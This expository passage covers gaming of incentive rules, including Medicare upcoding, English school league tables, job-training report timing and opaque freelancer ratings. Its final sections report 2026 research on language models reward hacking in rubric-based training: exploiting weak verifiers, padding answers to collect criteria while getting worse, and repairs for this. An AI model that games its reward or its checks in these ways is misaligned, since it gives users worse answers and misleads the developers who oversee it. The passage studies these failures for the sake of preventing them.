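Workers can respond to an incentive only if they notice it. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) studied bonus schemes whose ratchet effect gave workers a reason to hold back. In warehouse and online experiments, a complicated version of such a scheme hid this incentive, and people worked harder than they would have if they had fully understood it.

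In the earlier example of the two-month job, a worker who understood how the employer set the second month's target made 6 units in the first month and 10 in the second. Suppose the employer now calculates the target with a formula the worker can't follow. The worker sees only that extra units earn a bonus this month, so makes 10 units in both months.

| | Units made | Total bonus | Worker's gain after effort | Employer's gain after bonuses |
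| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker understands the target | 16 | 4 | 2.4 | 28 |
| Worker doesn't understand the target | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 36 |

The employer and worker together gain 6.4 more when the worker is confused, so in this sense the complicated rule is more efficient. But the worker does more for the same bonus and ends up worse off. An employer who chose a complicated rule for this reason would be profiting from the worker's mistake, and might lose the worker's trust when the worker discovered it.

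Confusion had the opposite effect in Pittsburgh, because the rule there already rewarded honesty and misunderstanding it could only do harm. The bonus scheme gave workers a reason to hold back, and those who missed it did what the employer wanted. A complex rule can therefore help whoever sets it by hiding a flaw, but it can just as easily hide the parts that work.

Abeler, Huffman and Raymond found that how well complexity hides an incentive also depends on workers' cognitive ability. Cognitive differences mattered in the boost experiment too, although its rule was simple. Corgnet and colleagues had tested their students on cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. Under performance pay without the boost button, more reflective students produced more, but when the button was available, they boosted more often and produced less than less reflective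 students.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent gaming by making a rule hard to understand, because the people most likely to work it out may be the ones whose work the employer most needs. Workers who can't follow the formula may still learn from experience, by noticing that a good month makes the next bonus harder to earn. They may also learn from a colleague, and a single worker who explains the scheme to others could undo the effect for a whole warehouse.

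A more capable agent could therefore respond to the same complicated rule by working less or by gaming it more. An AI model in training can find an exploit without understanding the rule, so a complicated rule would slow it down only if it made the exploit harder to find by trial and error.

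## Natural experiments: what organisations and workers did when a rule was revised

A hospital or a school may work under a revised reward rule for ten years and have time to hire specialists, buy software and copy its neighbours. Laboratory sessions are too short to show this, so researchers study natural experiments, in which somebody else, usually a government, changes a rule for its own reasons and leaves records from before and after. But the new rule usually applies to everyone at once, often alongside other changes, so there is seldom a clean comparison group. Researchers also rarely have a second record to check reported results against, like the workbooks that let Cadsby and colleagues count false words.

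### Medicare's severity groups

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid hospitals a flat price for each stay since 1983. The hospital assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group, which has a weight reflecting the average cost of treating such patients. Medicare multiplies this weight by the hospital's base rate, which ranged from $2,807 to $8,218 in 2008 depending on local costs (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2016, *Does Health IT Adoption Lead to Better Information or Worse Incentives?*).

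Under the old rule, a condition had at most two groups, one for patients with a complication and one for patients without. MedPAC (2010), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, explained the problem in a letter to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals were often paid no more for the sickest patients than for milder cases, so they had a reason to avoid the sickest patients and to specialise in profitable conditions. On 1 October 2007, CMS replaced the 538 groups with 745. Many conditions now had three levels: no complication, a complication, and a major complication.

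The main diagnosis or procedure determines the condition, and the secondary diagnoses determine the level. The figures below are for a patient admitted with poorly controlled diabetes, at a hospital with an invented base rate of $5,000.

| Secondary diagnosis on the bill | Level | Weight | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None that counts | No complication | 0.67 | $3,350 |
| Kidney stones | Complication | 0.80 | $4,000 |
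| End-stage renal disease | Major complication | 1.09 | $5,450 |

Listing one extra diagnosis on the bill can therefore raise the payment by $2,100. For coronary bypass surgery, which has only two levels, listing kidney stones would add nothing, but listing renal disease would raise the weight from 4.92 to 6.45 and the payment by $7,650.

CMS also rewrote the list of diagnoses that count as complications, which made the list more detailed and the higher payments harder to get. The list grew from 3,326 conditions to 4,922, but the new entries were much narrower, and a chronic disease usually no longer counted unless it had flared up. Of the patients treated in 2006, 78 per cent had a complication under the old criteria but only 40 per cent under the new ones.

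Hospitals had good reason to look harder for the diagnoses that still counted. Ballentine (2009), in *Coding and documentation*, told doctors that hospitals would have to put significant resources into better records to limit their losses. Dinerstein (2024), in *Hospital Billing*, recalls from his years as a doctor that hospitals responded by adding a new kind of employee to the ward team to make sure the notes supported the highest level of care. Charts filled up with Post-it notes asking whether the patient had a more specific diagnosis.

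### How much of the growth was coding

CMS estimated that changes in how hospitals documented and coded their patients raised average recorded severity by 2.5 per cent in 2008 and by 5.4 per cent in total by 2009. The increase was expensive because payments rise in proportion to recorded severity.

MedPAC checked the figure by calculating the average payment weight of patients treated in 2009 twice, once with the new groups and once with the 2007 groups. The average was 5.6 per cent higher with the new groups. CMS had meant the new groups to leave total payments unchanged, and had set their weights using bills from 2006, when hospitals had no reason to record the extra detail. MedPAC concluded that the increase could not reflect a real change in the patients, because both calculations used the same ones.

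A real rise in major complications between 2006 and 2009 could also have produced a gap, because the new groups would have picked it up and the old ones would have missed it, but it is unlikely to explain most of the growth. Of the 259 conditions with more than one level, all but one shifted towards the best-paid level within two years, and in 68 of them the top level's share of patients rose by at least ten percentage points. It is hard to think of a change in the nation's health that would do this to almost every condition at once. Long-term care hospitals, which moved to a similar system, had a smaller increase of 2.5 per cent over the two years. MedPAC had expected this, because these hospitals already coded more of their patients at the highest level and had less room to move up.

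CMS's actuaries had projected an increase of 4.8 per cent, and CMS would normally have cut all its rates in advance to cancel it out. But Congress limited the advance cut to 0.6 per cent in 2008 and 1.5 per cent in total by 2009, so Medicare overpaid hospitals by about $6.9 billion over the two years. In 2010, CMS proposed cutting rates by 2.9 per cent the following year to recover about half of this, and delaying a further 3.9 per cent cut that would stop new overpayments. MedPAC warned that total overpayments could reach $19 billion by the end of 2012, and that Medicare might never recover up to $12 billion of that. Congress later ordered CMS to recover $11 billion between 2014 and 2017.

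Cutting every hospital's rate also penalises hospitals that did not change their coding. Suppose two hospitals treat identical patients and each earns $100 million. One improves its coding and its recorded severity rises by 5.4 per cent, while the other changes nothing. If Medicare then cuts all rates by 5.4 per cent, the first hospital earns $99.7 million and the second earns $94.6 million. The cut protects taxpayers, but a hospital now has to code more intensively to keep its revenue roughly the same. MedPAC responded that all hospitals had the same incentive and capacity to benefit, so CMS should treat them alike.

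Amanda Cook and Susan Averett compared the new groups with the old ones in a national sample of hospital stays from 2005 to 2008. In a conference paper, *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* (2018), they reported preliminary results in which the new groups made patients look 4 to 6 per cent sicker. Recorded weights were also higher where the gap in pay between levels was larger, which they read as a sign of upcoding. Their published article of 2020 found a smaller effect, a 3 per cent rise in payment weights, according to *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024). The 2020 article also concluded that the upcoding spilled over to private insurers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Study Data from Bowling Green State University Update Knowledge of Healthcare Economics*. This is plausible,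 since other insurers often pay by the same groups and a hospital is unlikely to code their patients differently from Medicare patients.

### More complete records, or inflated ones?

"Upcoding" can mean any systematic move towards higher severity codes, or only an unjustified one. Gowrisankaran and his co-authors used the narrower meaning and looked for a way to distinguish inflated bills from complete ones.

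If hospitals are inflating their bills, the use of higher codes should increase most where the reward for them increased most. If they are only recording more of what is there, the increase should be largest where recording became easiest. Electronic medical records make some recording easier, with menus of diagnoses that match the billing codes and the option to copy a diagnosis from one day's note to the next. This should help more with medical patients than with surgical ones, because doctors who treat a disease are trained to document conditions, which the levels depend on, whereas surgeons mostly document the operation.

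The data covered Medicare patients at about 3,300 hospitals in 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. Because the new criteria were stricter, the share of patients at the top level fell from 72.3 to 29.4 per cent at hospitals that had electronic records in 2006, and from 72.5 to 28.0 per cent at the others. The fall was 1.6 percentage points smaller at the hospitals with electronic records. More detailed analysis showed a relative increase at these hospitals for medical patients but no significant change for surgical ones, and the increase was no larger where the reward had grown. Hospitals with electronic records also listed more major complications in some groups where these earned them nothing. In the first draft, *Does Hospital Electronic Medical Record Adoption Lead To Upcoding or More Accurate Coding?* (2016), Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no evidence of upcoding.

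The latest version, *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (2019), reports that money did affect coding before the reform. For each extra unit of weight between the lower and higher codes, worth $5,000 at the hospital in the example, hospitals used the higher code 0.63 percentage points more often. This link disappeared after the reform. Hospitals with electronic records used high codes 1.25 points more often after the reform, again only for patients who had not had surgery. The paper's explanation is that the new criteria made high codes so laborious to justify that the effort of recording began to matter more than the revenue.

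On this reading, the more detailed rule made coding less responsive to money. An earlier revision had the opposite effect. Until 1988, Medicare automatically put patients aged 70 or over in the higher-paid group; after that, it required a recorded complication. Leemore Dafny found in 2005 that hospitals then recorded more complications for these patients where the higher-paid group paid more. Gowrisankaran and colleagues suggest that coding systems have changed since then and that penalties for fraud have become much harsher.

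But their test detects only hospitals that inflate more when the reward is larger. It would miss a hospital that trains its staff to add every diagnosis that pays anything, whether or not the patients had the diagnoses. The comparison also removes anything that hospitals with and without electronic records both did. In the December 2016 version, Gowrisankaran and colleagues put the cost of more complete coding at hospitals with electronic records at $689.6 million a year, or 0.47 per cent of Medicare's hospital claims. The official estimate of all growth due to coding was more than ten times that percentage. So the paper's results don't contradict those of CMS and MedPAC, which measured the total growth and did not claim that the new codes were false. Cook and Averett's result is harder to reconcile with the paper's, because Cook and Averett did find higher weights where the gap in pay was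 larger.

### Why the bills cannot settle it

Under the new list, heart failure of a specified type counts as a complication if it is chronic and as a major complication if it is acute. Suppose a doctor writes only "heart failure" in the chart of a pneumonia patient. Someone from the billing side leaves a note asking whether it was acute, and the doctor writes that it was. The bill carries the same code whether the patient was gravely ill and the doctor had not bothered with the exact term, the case was borderline and the note influenced the doctor's answer, or the patient had nothing acute at all.

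Dinerstein reports that a coordinator asked him whether a patient's gangrene came from diabetes, the diagnosis that paid more, or from hardened arteries. The patient had both, each of which could have caused it, and Dinerstein thought the question had no answer.

Hospitals also leave money unclaimed, so they have some room to increase their bills honestly. In 2010, the average hospital gave a detailed code to only 55 per cent of its heart failure patients, though detailed codes generally paid more. When such a hospital starts recording the type of heart failure, its records improve as well as its bills rising.

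CMS requires the chart to support every complication on the bill, and an auditor can compare the two. But the hospital's own doctors wrote the chart, sometimes in reply to a question from the billing side, so passing an audit shows only that the bill matches the chart. This may be why audits find relatively little. Keith Joiner and colleagues estimated that CMS detected roughly $650 million a year in fraudulent upcoding in hospital and related claims between 2010 and 2019. Checking whether the patient had the condition would require evidence that doesn't depend on the doctor's wording, such as laboratory results or a second doctor's examination.

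Even accurate codes can distort payment. CMS sets each group's weight from the average cost of the patients hospitals have put in it. If better records move milder cases into the top group, Medicare pays too much for that group until the weights are recalculated. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the principal wanted. Fuller records eventually bring payments closer to what patients cost, but if the principal also wanted to avoid spending more, they undermined that aim for several years.

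### The growth continued after 2011

Crespin and colleagues studied 37.9 million discharges from 553 hospitals in five states between 2011 and 2019. They used "upcoding" broadly, to include accurate coding. They used 2011 coding patterns, such as how often a hospital put patients of a given age, health and length of stay at the top level, to predict coding in later years.

| Top-level discharges per 1,000 people | |
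| --- | --- |
| 2011, actual | 17.2 |
| 2019, predicted from 2011 coding | 19.4 |
| 2019, actual | 24.2 |

The actual increase was 41 per cent, but changes in patients and hospitals explained an increase of only 13 per cent. The average length of stay remained close to 4.9 days, which would be surprising if patients had become so much sicker. Crespin and colleagues estimate that the unexplained part was worth $14.6 billion in 2019, including $4.6 billion from Medicare and $5.8 billion from private insurers.

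The largest increase was in heart failure. Between 2016 and 2019, the share of heart failure patients with a code for one specific type, acute on chronic diastolic failure, rose from 2.7 to 20.6 per cent. The disease itself is unlikely to have spread that much in three years, but hospitals may partly have been following instructions, because CMS and the national statistics office published guidance in 2017 on how to specify the type of heart failure. Over the same study period, the share of hospitals with certified electronic records rose from 28 to 96 per cent.

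Crespin and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, because some patients may have been sicker in ways that billing data don't show. But the estimate might be too low for other reasons. They measured patients' underlying health by an index of pre-existing conditions, which rose by 14 per cent from 2011 to 2015 and by 19 per cent from 2016 to 2019. If hospitals were also recording pre-existing conditions more thoroughly, the model would have counted some of the new coding as illness. They also left out other kinds of upcoding, such as choosing a better-paid main diagnosis. Because the national diagnosis codes changed in the middle of the period, they had to assume that upcoding stayed constant between 2015 and 2016.

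Hospitals were still moving patients into higher categories twelve years after the revision. CMS and MedPAC had predicted the jump in the first two years quite accurately. A study of one evening in a call centre could not detect a response like the slower climb over the following decade, but that climb is also harder to attribute to the rule because so much else was changing.

Extra diagnoses can also affect another Medicare programme, which penalises hospitals when too many patients return soon after discharge, allowing for how ill the patients were. Readmission rates seemed to fall after it began. Grabowski, Cutler and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found that a change in electronic billing standards at about the same time had let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. Patients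 with more diagnoses look sicker, which lowers the adjusted readmission rate even if just as many return. When the researchers accounted for the new standards, the improvement shrank. An evaluator who relied on the adjusted rates would have given the programme too much credit, even if hospitals hadn't intended to make their rates look better.

### English schools and the qualifications that counted

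The disputed behaviour is easier to see in English schools, because every examination entry is recorded. For years, the main figure in the government's school performance tables was the share of pupils who gained at least five good grades at GCSE, the examinations pupils take at about 16. Vocational qualifications could count in place of GCSEs, and some were worth four or more. According to the Department for Education, entries for these qualifications rose from about 15,000 in 2004 to 575,000 in 2010.

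In her 2011 *Review of Vocational Education* for the government, Alison Wolf, an expert on education and employment, argued that school league tables encouraged schools to steer pupils towards qualifications that improved the school's figures but did little for the pupils' prospects. Ministers then cut the number of qualifications that counted as equivalent to GCSEs from more than 3,000 to 125. From the 2014 tables, each counted as a single GCSE, and no more than two could count for any pupil.

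In 2016, the government replaced the main figure with Progress 8, which adds up a pupil's results in eight slots and compares the total with that of pupils who had similar results at 11. English and mathematics count double, three slots are for academic subjects such as sciences, history and languages, and three are open to other GCSEs or approved vocational qualifications. The old measure rewarded schools for concentrating on pupils just below the pass mark, whereas a school's Progress 8 score rises when any pupil gets a higher grade in one of the slots.

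But an empty slot scored nothing, so schools now had a reason to fill it with a qualification they could teach quickly. Many chose the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate in using office software that some schools taught in a few days. Entries passed 100,000 in 2016. Researchers at Education Datalab, which analyses school data, found that pupils scored much better in it than in their GCSEs. The government later removed it from the list.

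This looks like displacement, since under each version of the rule schools favoured a qualification that gave many points for little teaching time. But the revision limited how much they could gain from an easy qualification. A computing certificate could fill one slot out of eight, whereas a single course had once supplied most of the five passes a school needed.

Entry figures show which courses schools chose, but not what pupils would otherwise have learned in those hours, and some pupils may have found a course in spreadsheets useful. All state schools in England faced the new measure at about the same time, so there were no similar schools still under the old one to compare them with.

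### Job-training agencies and the day that counted

A training agency can improve its results by choosing when to report them, without changing the training. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, local agencies in the United States trained poor and unemployed people from 1983 until 2000, and agencies that met performance standards received extra money. One important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency formally closed their file. The agency could choose that day, within a limited period after the training ended.

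An invented example illustrates the gain from this choice. Suppose 100 people finish a course and 50 have jobs on the last day. Within three months, 8 of those 50 lose their jobs, and 20 of the other 50 find jobs and keep them.

| When the agency records employment | Recorded employment rate |
| --- | --- |
| On the last day of training, for everyone | 50% |
| Three months later, for everyone | 62% |
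| At once for those with jobs, later for the rest | 70% |

The third method lets an agency report more success than existed on any single day. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies did time their reports this way, closing the files of employed trainees promptly and keeping the others open in the hope that those trainees would find jobs. Agencies also adjusted their timing around the end of the accounting year, depending on how they stood against the standard. Courty and Marschke found that this gaming took resources away from training and made the programme less effective.

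The federal government revised its measures several times. In one revision, it began counting employment at a fixed point about three months after the trainee left, so agencies could no longer choose the day on which employment was measured. The change also gave agencies a reason to stay in touch with trainees around that point, which might mean really helping them keep a job or just phoning them at the right time.

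In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), Courty and Marschke use revisions like this to test for gaming more generally. If an organisation recorded a measure before rewarding it, a researcher can compare how closely the measure followed the true objective before and after the reward began. For example, a ten-point difference in the employment measure might go with a $500 difference in what the training adds to people's earnings. If the same ten points go with only $200 once the measure carries a reward, people are probably raising the measure in ways that don't help trainees. Courty and Marschke found that the link weakened in the training programme after a measure came into use.

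The test is attractive for cases like Medicare's because researchers can use it without observing an agency's gaming or knowing how the gaming works. But it requires a separate estimate of the true objective from both periods, and principals who had one would have less need of a proxy. The link between the proxy and the objective could also weaken for reasons other than gaming, such as a change in the local labour market or in the kind of people who enrol.

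### Freelancers under a rating they could not read

Hospitals, schools and agencies could all read the rule they worked under. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied an online freelance platform where workers lost that ability. Clients had rated freelancers with stars, and everyone could see how the platform averaged the ratings. The ratings gradually rose until almost every freelancer looked excellent, so they no longer helped clients choose. The platform replaced them with an algorithmic score and kept the criteria secret.

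Rahman followed the change for more than three years through interviews, documents and observation as a registered user. Some freelancers experimented to find out what raised their score, for example by changing the kinds of contract they took. Others used the platform less and avoided new clients who might damage a score they didn't know how to repair. Their choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for income, and whether their score had already dropped.

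Freelancers who experimented spent time on changes that might do nothing, and could not tell afterwards whether their efforts had worked or the formula had changed. Those who held back gave up paid work. Even freelancers whose clients were happy could see their score fall without learning why. They could not ignore the score because it affected their access to future clients.

Agents in Ederer and colleagues' model of strategic opacity can protect themselves by doing both tasks. These freelancers were worse off, because a freelancer who doesn't know what the tasks are can't do that and may reasonably decide it is safest to take fewer jobs. If so, a secret rule can reduce useful work as well as gaming.

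In an interview, a freelancer can explain that she turned a client down to protect her score, whereas a hospital's bills don't record why a doctor chose a word. But Rahman had no comparable platform that kept its old ratings, and he didn't measure whether the secret score gave clients a more accurate picture of the freelancers' work. It may have, since it at least distinguished between freelancers whose star ratings looked the same. The platform could have tested this by showing the formula to a random half of its freelancers and comparing the quality of their work with that of the rest.

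## Training experiments: language models rewarded by detailed rubrics

Developers of language models can train copies of one model under different reward rules and ask independent judges to grade the answers, which is the comparison the freelance platform could have run. Several teams did this in 2026 with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for marking an answer. Rubrics can be very detailed, and a sample of 500 questions from one collection had about 26 criteria per question. Training raised the models' scores, but in medicine it often made their answers worse.

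### How a rubric becomes a reward

A program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't check medical advice in the same way. Developers therefore write a rubric for each question, or have another model write one. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question and writes several answers, often 8 or 16. It doesn't see the rubric.
2. A second model, the verifier, compares each answer with the rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met.
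3. A program adds up the weights and gives each answer a reward between 0 and 1.
4. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average for that question, and less likely to write answers like the others.

Some criteria describe things an answer should contain. Others have negative weights and describe things it should avoid. A common formula is:

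reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

In an invented example, a user has burned their hand on the stove and asks what to do. A short answer says only to hold the hand under cool running water for 20 minutes. A padded answer adds a page of advice, including a suggestion to put butter on the burn, which can make it worse.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer | Padded answer without the cooling advice or the butter |
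| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says to cool the burn for 20 minutes | 4 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Lists signs that the burn needs a doctor | 2 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Suggests two ways to relieve pain | 2 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Explains the degrees of burn | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Recommends a doctor if in doubt | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Gives advice that could worsen the burn | −2 | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
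| Reward | | 6/12 = 0.50 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

The padded answer loses 2 points for the butter but gains 6 for everything else. The last answer leaves out the most important advice and still scores higher than the short one.

Suppose the model writes three short answers and one padded one. The average reward is 0.58. The usual training method subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the padded answer +1.73 and each short answer −0.58. The model then becomes more likely to pad its answers, even though it was never given the rubric and may have written the padded answer by chance.

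The fault here is in the rubric, which gives too little weight to harmful advice and none to brevity. Every mark in this table is correct, so a better verifier wouldn't help. In other cases, the verifier can be at fault because it credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. The two faults need different fixes, but a developer who watches only the reward can't tell them apart.

### Training against a weak verifier

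Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they trained one copy of the model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same settings.

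A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers during training, but its grades did not affect the rewards. In a check before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three members reject the same four, the rate is 40 per cent.

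| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Training increased the number of false credits as well as their rate. A higher rate wouldn't by itself prove that the model was cheating more, because the rate also rises when there are fewer genuine credits. If 39 of 100 new credits were false at first and 39 of 60 were false later, the rate would rise from 39 to 65 per cent with no increase in false credits. The weak verifier's scores also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the rate rose about as much for larger, more capable versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

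The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak verifier raised the score to a peak of 0.293 after 200 steps, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Another model sorted the 53,447 false credits from the four runs into three kinds:

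- **Partly met criteria (36.0 per cent).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer supplies only some. For example, it says to cool a burn but not for how long.
- **Unstated content (34.6 per cent).** The verifier credits something that the answer implies but never says, or accepts a claim without the explanation that the criterion requires.
- **Loose matching (29.4 per cent).** The answer mentions the right topic, or a related idea, but doesn't make the specific point.

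The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions across subgroups were similar. In the largest subgroup, 32.9 per cent of all cases, the criterion required two things together and the answer contained only one. Splitting these criteria might help the verifier, but it would make the rubric longer. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

Before any training, the panel gave the 7-billion-parameter model 0.25 on medical questions without the rubric's criteria in its instructions and 0.75 with them. The second score was higher than any the model reached during training without the criteria, because it could already write much of what the rubric rewarded. These scores don't measure whether the answers were better in other ways.

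The researchers turned this into a warning signal by measuring how likely the model was, when given only the question, to write the answers it had written with the rubric's guidance. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the signal to decide when to stop training without needing a panel.

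### When every mark can be right and the answer worse

A strong verifier doesn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong verifier against the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they had no rubric.

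| Rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse on every other rating. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a related measure, overall quality still fell less with the strong verifier than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

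The instructions to the judges may have exaggerated the reversal. Judges had to score a list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and base the factual rating on the number of false claims. Longer answers tend to contain more false claims even when their claims are just as reliable. When the researchers tracked answers to the same questions through training, answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The researchers also trained each configuration only once, so some differences between runs could be due to chance.

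Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from what rubrics reward. Criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be misleading or tedious.

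During training, the share of content criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was on safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any answer. Longer answers tended to meet more content criteria but no more avoidance criteria.

These links are only correlations. To show that the imbalance causes the damage, someone would have to compare a model trained on the usual rubrics with one trained on rubrics that give more weight to avoidance. The judges' preference for the untrained model was weaker on questions from HealthBench, which gives avoidance 22.5 per cent of the weight. This result doesn't provide that comparison, because the researchers trained the model on the original rubrics and used HealthBench only for testing.

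### What adding up the criteria does

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the reversal to the weighted sum instead. Its researchers trained two sizes of another small model, Qwen3, on medical rubrics and measured each model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which are similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

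In the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The pattern appeared in all three runs and in the larger model. Most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

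A weighted sum gives a criterion the same credit however difficult it is to meet. If recognising an emergency and reminding someone to drink water carry equal weight, a language model gets as much reward for the reminder, which it can already write without effort. This is the low-effort gaming described in the multitask model, with a fixed reward for each criterion.

The researchers checked this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording the change in reward. They compared the sum with two alternatives. One grouped the original criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. The other, which they call ProRubric, rewrote each group as a single description with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". An answer that fits the failure clause gets no credit for that group.

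| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an extra item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the summed reward, deleting the key advice barely lowered the reward, and naming an item more than made up for the loss. ProRubric penalised the unnecessary test, but its penalty for deleting the key advice was still no larger than the gain from naming an item.

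In the burn example, if the cooling advice and the avoidance of harm form one group and the other four criteria form another, with each group worth 6 points, all three answers score 0.50 because each completes one group. Padding no longer wins, but it still makes up for missing the main advice because the program adds the groups' scores together.

The team then trained the smaller model under each version:

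| How the researchers trained the model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
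| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly improved them, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one score worked about as well as ProRubric. This left the criteria unchanged, so a long list of criteria can do less harm than it does when the scores for each criterion are added up.

However, ProRubric recovered less than 40 per cent of the lost appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues may still be right that the loss occurs because rubrics omit important faults, though the failure clauses, which name some of those faults, added only about two points. The researchers also trained a model to imitate example answers supplied with the rubrics, without a reward. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the questions themselves weren't the problem, although this model did worse on a difficult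 science exam.

The effect also varied by subject. On similar measures, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. Naming an item without analysing it earned much more reward in medicine than in writing, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers don't know why writing improved.

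### Repairing a rubric before training

A developer can also look for exploits before the model finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, another model revises the rubric to catch the flaw. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks until the revised rubric checks the city's location.

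The cycle runs up to seven times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the original rubrics and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. When the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7 per cent. A concrete exploit seems to be much more useful for repairing a rubric than a general critique.

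On one set of questions, repairing the rubrics raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement there must have come from better criteria rather than more of them.

The team then trained three small models on the rubrics. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures. In length-adjusted comparisons with a reference model, a judge preferred the smallest model's answers 15.6 per cent of the time before training, 18.2 per cent after training with the original rubrics and 24.3 per cent after training with the repaired ones. For the newest model, the difference between the two sets of rubrics was less than one percentage point, with 41.7 per cent for the original rubrics and 42.4 per cent for the repaired ones.

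These judges compared whole answers, so the gains can't just reflect better performance on the training rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues still call this indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they didn't measure exploitation during training. In later rounds, the attacker found fewer flaws that led to a repair, but a model trying many thousands of answers in training may find an exploit the attacker missed.

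### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the rubric fixed but ignored a random part of it at each training step. All answers to a question were scored on the same remaining criteria, so they could be compared fairly. The team trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had a stronger model grade their answers to separate questions.

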